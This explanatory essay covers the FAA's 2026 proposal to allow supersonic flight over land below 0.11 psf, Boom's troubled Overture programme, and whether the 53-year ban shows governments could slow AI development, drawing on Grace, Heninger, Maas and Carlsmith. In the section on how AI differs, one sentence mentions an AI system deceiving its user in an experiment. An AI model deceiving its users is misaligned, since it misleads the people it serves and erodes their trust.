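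The FAA published its proposal in July 2026 and gave the public 45 days to comment. It argued that a complete ban no longer made sense now that manufacturers had shown they could keep booms from reaching the ground. It also wanted the United States to lead in setting global standards. The FAA chose not to wait for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which does not expect to finish its own standard for low-boom cruise until 2031.

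### What the proposal would allow

Under the proposal, a civil aircraft could fly faster than Mach 1 over the United States if its boom did not exceed 0.11 psf at the surface, less than a tenth of the median boom over Oklahoma City.

The FAA took the 0.11 psf figure from measurements of NASA's Mach cutoff flights and from a 1980 Department of Transportation study of Concorde's "secondary" booms in New England. These booms had bent or bounced back down from the upper atmosphere and reached the ground far from the aircraft. Researchers recorded them with microphones and vibration sensors, then matched the recordings to airline schedules and radar tracks. The FAA judged that anything below 0.11 psf was either the faint rumble of Mach cutoff or a secondary boom that nobody heard.

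The limit is therefore based on what Mach cutoff can achieve. The FAA concedes that it still lacks the data to base a limit on what people can tolerate. In 1973 it responded to the same lack of data by limiting speed, and it now proposes to allow almost no boom. The new limit is a little looser than the 1973 exception for flights with no measurable boom. The bigger change is that an operator would need permission only once and would not need FAA approval for each flight or route.

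To get that permission, an operator would have to show through measurements, modeling or another approved method that its aircraft can stay within 0.11 psf, including secondary booms as well as those that travel straight down. It would also need a reliable way to stay within the limit on ordinary flights. For Mach cutoff, this might mean telling the FAA where its weather data comes from, which model it uses to predict booms, and how the crew will avoid flying too fast. The FAA expects the first operators to rely on flight tests, and later ones to use computer models checked against the test results.

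These methods partly answer the FAA's 1973 objection that pilots could not tell whether their boom was reaching the ground. Equipment on board or staff at a dispatch center could now calculate the highest speed that would keep the boom from reaching the ground, though the result would be only as accurate as the weather data.

The FAA estimates that the rule would save $2,419,771 in paperwork over five years. It assumes that five operators would otherwise apply for a special flight authorization in each of the last three of those years, and that each application would cost the operator and the agency about $170,000 combined. That is 15 applications, while the agency has granted only four authorizations so far. The estimate is also a poor measure of the rule's value, because special flight authorizations cover research and testing and would not have let an airline run a supersonic service over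 land. The FAA did not quantify the benefits of supersonic travel, and it could not estimate what operators would spend to keep their sonic booms from reaching the ground.

The proposal alone would not allow a supersonic airliner to enter service. The FAA must set takeoff and landing noise limits before it certifies a new aircraft type, and it has left those limits to a second rule. FAA's *Supersonic Flight* says that this rule will also cover noise during supersonic cruise, and that the agency aims to finish both rules by mid-2027. ICAO has developed a takeoff and landing standard that would hold new supersonic designs to the same limits as modern passenger jets, and the FAA intends to consider it. The second rule would also set up periodic reviews, which the 1973 rule lacked.

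The mid-2027 target looks ambitious because the FAA does not seem to have proposed the second rule yet. Meeting the target might also mean setting a permanent limit for cruise before the evidence is available, since NASA plans to test the X-59 over the next few years.

### Would the X-59's thump be legal?

The FAA's proposed rule would probably not allow the kind of low-boom aircraft that NASA and the Pentagon have pursued. The FAA wrote that the rule would not permit low-boom flights above 0.11 pounds per square foot (psf), and it treats aircraft shaped well enough to meet that limit as something industry may develop in the future. NASA's target of 75 PLdB does not convert directly into psf, because perceived loudness depends on how abruptly the pressure rises as well as how much. But a Pentagon research program on quiet supersonic aircraft in the early 2000s aimed for about 0.3 psf, nearly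 three times the proposed limit.

This is an odd result for a rule meant to encourage quieter aircraft. Low-boom design works largely by making the pressure rise more slowly, and a limit on peak pressure does little to reward that. A company with a quiet Mach 1.4 jet would be little better off than under the ban. The second rule could fix this by using a measure of loudness, but investors do not yet know whether it will.

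### Objections to the proposal

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, considers the limit too strict, and there is a good case for that view. The FAA does not require other aircraft to be nearly inaudible, and no one has shown that annoyance begins at 0.11 psf. For now, the limit also makes supersonic flight over land depend on Mach cutoff, so Overture could use its full speed only over water.

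The FAA's best defense of a low limit is that many people in Oklahoma City rejected the test booms, and nobody has surveyed a city that has lived with softer ones for years. The FAA can raise the limit after the X-59 flights, but lowering a generous limit would be harder once airlines had bought aircraft that depended on it.

People worried about noise have reasons to object too. The FAA does not propose to regulate focus booms, the stronger booms that an aircraft makes when it accelerates through Mach 1 or turns sharply. It says these are brief, affect small areas, and are manageable with careful flying. That may be true, but a daily service might accelerate over roughly the same place every time. The agency has also asked whether to review only an operator's initial demonstration and not its later flights. In August 2025 it held eight listening sessions on supersonic flight, all with manufacturers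 and trade associations. Residents could comment only after the proposal was published.

The proposal sets no limits on emissions, although supersonic flight burns several times as much fuel as subsonic flight. The FAA exempted the rule from a full environmental assessment because it anticipated no environmental impacts. That is plausible for the rule alone, which will not by itself put a supersonic airliner into service. But the agency also justifies the rule as a first step toward regular supersonic travel, and it is inconsistent to count the benefits of that future industry but not its emissions.

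### Has the industry revived?

Supersonic development is more active than it was a decade ago, but there is still no supersonic airliner. The FAA knows of two manufacturers developing supersonic aircraft to carry passengers in the United States. Boom is the most prominent, and *Supersonic Flight's New Golden Age Getting Closer* (Daleo, July 2026) described it as leading the push to bring back high-speed commercial travel.

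Boom's Overture would carry 60 to 80 passengers at Mach 1.7. The company has collected 130 orders and pre-orders from United, American and Japan Airlines, according to InternetUA's *Повернення надзвукової авіації* (2026). Such numbers are a poor guide to sales, as airlines showed when they abandoned options to buy Concorde.

By October 2026, Ars Technica had reported growing doubts about Boom's plan to launch Overture by 2029 as the company turned to making natural gas turbines for AI data centers (Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026)). Scott Kirby, the chief executive of United, one of Boom's first customers, said of the 2029 date, "It's not going to happen." He expected the aircraft to take longer, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026), but did not say which milestone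 he meant.

The engine has been a serious obstacle. Rolls-Royce left the project in 2022, and InternetUA reports that GE, Safran and Pratt & Whitney declined to take part, so Boom had to develop an engine itself. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) describes the first run of a prototype of the engine's core, in November 2026. The same core is meant for both Overture's engine and a 42-megawatt turbine that generates electricity on the ground. The engine and the turbine would share more than 75 percent of their parts, and the turbine will come first.

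Boom plans to use the turbines to earn money and to prove that the core is reliable before it carries passengers. This is a sensible way to pay for an engine that the established manufacturers would not build. It also gives the company a second business that could do well even if Overture never flies. Boom Supersonic (2026) announced a factory that would make 2 gigawatts of turbines a year, or about 48 machines.

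This is modest evidence against the view that the ban was the main obstacle to supersonic airliners. Boom's airline customers signed up while the ban was in place, and doubts about Boom's schedule grew after the government promised to lift it. But eighteen months is a short time in aircraft development, and investors still cannot be sure what the final rules will allow. Boom hopes to test a complete engine in mid-2027, about when the FAA is due to finish both rules.

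## Does the case show that AI development can be slowed?

The ban is good evidence that a government can restrict a glamorous technology for half a century using ordinary rules. It is much weaker evidence that governments could slow AI, because supersonic airliners made little money and nobody could have flown one in secret.

The question became topical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing the development of the most advanced AI. *Trump's Uninformed Blundering About the AI Slowdown Could Literally Threaten Humankind's Future* (Tangermann, 2026) reported that President Trump disliked the idea and wanted to beat China. *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that the Chinese government also rejected the calls. Later that month, *The Case Against Pacing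 the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026), published in Time, opposed pacing too.

On September 22, Aaron Thierry (2026), a doctoral researcher at Cardiff University, posted a thread about supposedly unstoppable technologies that societies had stopped or reduced to a niche. Thierry used supersonic flight to answer the claim that "the money is too big to stop", arguing that Congress cut off funding for the American airliner in 1971 and that the ban that followed has held for 53 years.

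The dates are right, but they refer to two different kinds of restraint. Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner, while the FAA restricted where civil aircraft could fly at supersonic speed. Only the FAA's ban could have stopped companies from spending their own money on a supersonic airliner, and in 1973 hardly any American company wanted to.

### The argument from precedent

Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, made the general argument at length in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She addressed people who feared that AI might cause human extinction but dismissed slowing it down as futile or extreme. She used "slowing down" to mean anything from cutting general funding to halting some kinds of work until researchers were confident it was safe.

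Grace replied that the world already holds back many valuable technologies out of concern for safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and the genetic modification of humans, which countries barely pursue even though no explicit international agreement forbids it. She also thinks that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

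Supersonic flight is in neither Grace's list nor AI Impacts' broader collection of cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. When Grace returned to the argument in 2026, she asked skeptics whether they really believed that funding, the cost of inputs and regulation have no effect on the pace of technology. If these factors do have an effect, governments can change the pace, and a large delay may be enough even if a permanent halt is impossible.

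The history of the SST supports that modest claim, since the program depended on public money and ended when the funding stopped. The ban is a precedent for AI only if the government held back something it really wanted, the restriction lasted because of that choice, and similar conditions exist for AI.

### Did the government give up something it wanted?

Arena Magazine's *The Dream of Speed* points out that three presidents supported the SST. Gourgey (2026), in *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, writes that William Shurcliff's campaign against it seemed hopeless when he began it in the spring of 1967. Congress ended the program four years later, which is fair evidence that a technology can be stopped even when powerful people are committed to it.

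But by 1971 the value of the SST was in doubt. In an essay for the legal forum Verfassungsblog, the researcher Matthijs Maas warns against dismissing cases of restraint too quickly because the technology's value was doubtful. People remember the dangerous weapons that states built but forget those that were planned and never built. When a state gives up a technology because of its risks, later observers may assume that the technology was never viable and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas thinks this makes restraint look rarer than it is.

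Maas warns that an abandoned technology can seem unviable only in hindsight. Doubts about the American SST's viability do not rest on hindsight alone, because Concorde and the Tu-144 both failed commercially, mostly on routes the ban did not cover. The warning applies better to supersonic business jets, which nobody has sold and whose market the ban probably damaged most.

### Why did the ban last?

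AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by Jeffrey Heninger, argues that ordinary institutions might be enough to stop AI development for a long time, without the global police state that some people think it would require. Heninger imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would not build another new nuclear power plant until 2023. That person might expect a war or a dictatorship. Instead, regulators kept adding requirements until new plants were uneconomical, and the rest of society carried on. Most of Heninger's evidence concerns global pauses of about 50 years.

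The overland ban fits this pattern well, although Heninger does not use it as an example. One agency imposed it with one rule, and pilots could comply by watching a dial. Heninger also points out that restrictions are easier to enact than to repeal. The coalition that won a restriction still exists afterward, and the industry it defeated has less money and influence. The FAA promised in 1973 to review the rule but set no date, and the promise did little to make repeal easier.

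But 53 years is a less impressive record than it seems, because so few companies tried to fly faster than sound over the United States. Technologies also stall for long periods without any ban. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examined 11 measures of performance, such as the length of bridges and the speed of cars, and found 18 plateaus lasting 21 years on average. The longest was in the altitude record for human flight, which had not risen for 53 years even though no law prevented anyone from going higher.

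An AI restriction would face commercial pressure from the start, so it would be harder to maintain. Heninger thinks a very long restriction survives only if each generation persuades the next to keep it. Support for the speed limit had faded in Washington by 2025, but the objection to sonic booms had not, since the FAA's proposed replacement would still keep nearly all booms from reaching the ground.

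### How AI differs from supersonic flight

Maas lists features that seem to have helped restrain past technologies: a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. The American SST had all of these, but Maas thinks they are absent or weaker in AI.

A commenter on Grace's 2026 argument objected that restraining AI combines three difficulties, and that none of Grace's examples had overcome all three. First, the danger has little political salience, no scientific consensus behind it, and no concrete example that would convince an outsider. Second, stopping superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would have massive, concrete economic costs. Third, countries would have to coordinate quickly.

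The answer was that history offers many examples of costly restraint and global coordination, so the real dispute is about the lack of consensus and public concern. Treating that lack as permanent means assuming that AI safety advocates cannot win because they have not won yet, even though public concern is already high and rising. Another part of the answer was that giving up future gains is different from damaging the existing economy, and nobody was proposing to take away today's language models.

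This is a good reply about public opinion, but examples of governments overcoming each difficulty separately do not show that they can overcome them together. The supersonic case does not show this either, because it involved none of the difficulties. People had already heard the booms, the ban took away almost no existing business, and the United States could act alone.

The harm from sonic booms was immediate, while the worst harms people fear from AI are forecasts. The comparison still has some support, because the FAA also acted early, before any civil SST was in service, and put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to fly one. Grace suggests that advocates produce compelling demonstrations of AI's risks, much as the Oklahoma City test demonstrated the effects of booms. But residents there experienced a weaker form of the actual nuisance, whereas someone who watches an AI system deceive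 its user in an experiment still needs a theory of how that could lead to a global catastrophe.

Profit is probably the most important difference between the two cases. The SST needed a subsidy, while AI attracts enormous private investment. Grace's best reply is that an AI likely to destroy its makers is worthless to them, so they have no deep economic incentive to build it. That would restrain them only if they believed the AI was that dangerous, and she accepts that they may misjudge the danger or care more about a chance of success. In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she said it is probably easier to slow a technology before particular people stand to make a lot of money from it the next year. The FAA acted at that stage, but AI is already past it.

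Very few companies could build a supersonic airliner, whereas anyone can copy a finished AI model. But advanced AI depends on chips that only a handful of companies can make, as both Thierry and Heninger stress. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) agrees that this gives governments leverage. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself.) He warns, however, that better algorithms get more out of each chip and that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor, so any chips that regulators fail to control become more powerful over time. Aviation had no equivalent problem, because better wing designs never made it possible to build an airliner without a large industrial operation.

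Violations of the supersonic ban are also easy to detect, because people within tens of miles can hear the sonic boom. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa notes that inspectors would soon recognize a nuclear plant under construction but might struggle to tell a data center training an AI from one updating a search engine. Heninger answers that training a leading model takes a lot of computing power, which is expensive and easy to track. That is convincing for the largest training runs but much less so for research on algorithms.

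The ban exempted the armed forces, so it is not evidence about whether rival powers would give up a military advantage. Thierry offers a better precedent for that, the 1995 agreement by China and other major powers to ban blinding laser weapons, even though China had been marketing one. Heninger gives a less encouraging example, the Soviet Union, which kept developing biological weapons after signing treaties against doing so. The exemption did limited harm because a fighter jet's boom affects only the people near its path. Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case one exempt military program could defeat the purpose of a ban.

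The United States dropped out of the race to build a civil supersonic aircraft while its rivals carried on, and it lost little because their aircraft failed. Grace has suggested that if America slowed its AI work alone, China might take this as a sincere signal of danger and start to worry too. Congress's 1971 vote had no such effect on Britain, France or the Soviet Union, but it is a poor test of her idea because Congress was not warning them of a shared catastrophe.

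The ban limited the use of supersonic aircraft but left companies free to design and build them. According to Arena Magazine, Shurcliff's Citizens' League had wanted to go further and halt the construction of all commercial SSTs, in the United States and abroad.

Korzekwa suggests that this difference matters less than it seems, because limits on use also slow development. From around 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of nuclear plants, so the industry gained less of the experience that would have made them cheaper and safer. Something similar probably happened with small supersonic jets. But Korzekwa is very uncertain whether it would happen with AI, since companies might be able to develop dangerous systems while releasing very little. An AI rule modeled on the overland ban could keep a product off the market while its developer went on improving it in private.

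### Would progress jump when a restriction ended?

Some people who worry about AI also worry that a pause would create an overhang, meaning progress that builds up in a technology's inputs while the technology itself stands still. If governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years and then lifted the ban completely, companies could immediately train new systems with far more computing power, because chips would have kept improving. Capabilities might then leap, leaving researchers and the public less time to adjust than if progress had been steady. Carlsmith counts this among the ways restraint could do harm.

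For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* Heninger went through several hundred graphs, looking for the same pattern elsewhere: steady growth, a pause with an outside cause, and then a rapid return to the old trend. He found no good example.

Among cases where outside events paused progress, the land speed record came closest to returning to its old trend. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, and during the war engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years but did not quite reach the old trend. Fiber-optic cables returned to their old trend after a pause, but technical problems with the cables had caused that pause, so their recovery is a poor guide to what follows a ban.

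Heninger offers several explanations. Temporary bans tend to become permanent or be replaced by other strict rules. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, who may not come back. Suppliers that lose a major customer have less reason to improve their products.

Supersonic flight is a natural further test, though Heninger does not discuss it. Concorde's designers worked without digital simulators or computer-aided design software, according to Boom Supersonic's *Looking back at Concorde and forward to Overture*. If better tools had created a large overhang over half a century, new designs should be far ahead of Concorde. But Boom's Overture would fly more slowly than Concorde and carry fewer passengers. It might be cheaper to run, but no airline has operated one yet.

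Heninger's explanations fit this case well. The proposed replacement for the ban is also strict, and the established engine makers left Boom to develop its own engine.

The case is only mild evidence against overhang in AI, the idea that progress jumps once a pause ends. The ban is still in force, so any such jump could not have happened yet. The ban also never covered the oceans, so the pause was only partial, and drag and fuel costs would have slowed progress anyway.

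AI could also catch up much faster than aviation. A new airliner takes many years to design and certify, but a company with enough chips could start training a larger model on the day a pause ended. Heninger expects chips to improve more slowly during a pause, because AI is one of their main markets. But if companies could keep selling their existing models, demand for chips might stay high and an overhang would be more likely.

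### The ban as a warning

Other writers see the ban as an example of the harm restraint can do. Freethink's *Technophobia has a body count* describes an imaginary world in which there was no backlash against sonic booms and engineers made supersonic jets as safe as other aircraft. Dourado and Hammond, who argue for repeal, take a similar view. These critics see the ban's 53 years as a sign of failure. The FAA kept it for decades without finding out how much noise people would accept.

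The best criticism of the ban is that limiting speed gave manufacturers little reason to build a quieter aircraft. An AI rule could go wrong in the same way if it held back safety research along with everything else, or if it gave companies no way to earn permission by making their systems safer.

Grace has noticed that people who say AI is too valuable to stop often also complain that drug regulators hold up valuable medicines. Similarly, critics who say the overland ban deprived the world of supersonic travel imply that regulation can hold back a valuable technology for decades. Those who cite the ban as a success have to accept that the public lost something worth having. Both arguments depend on the ban having had a large effect, and for large airliners it probably did not.
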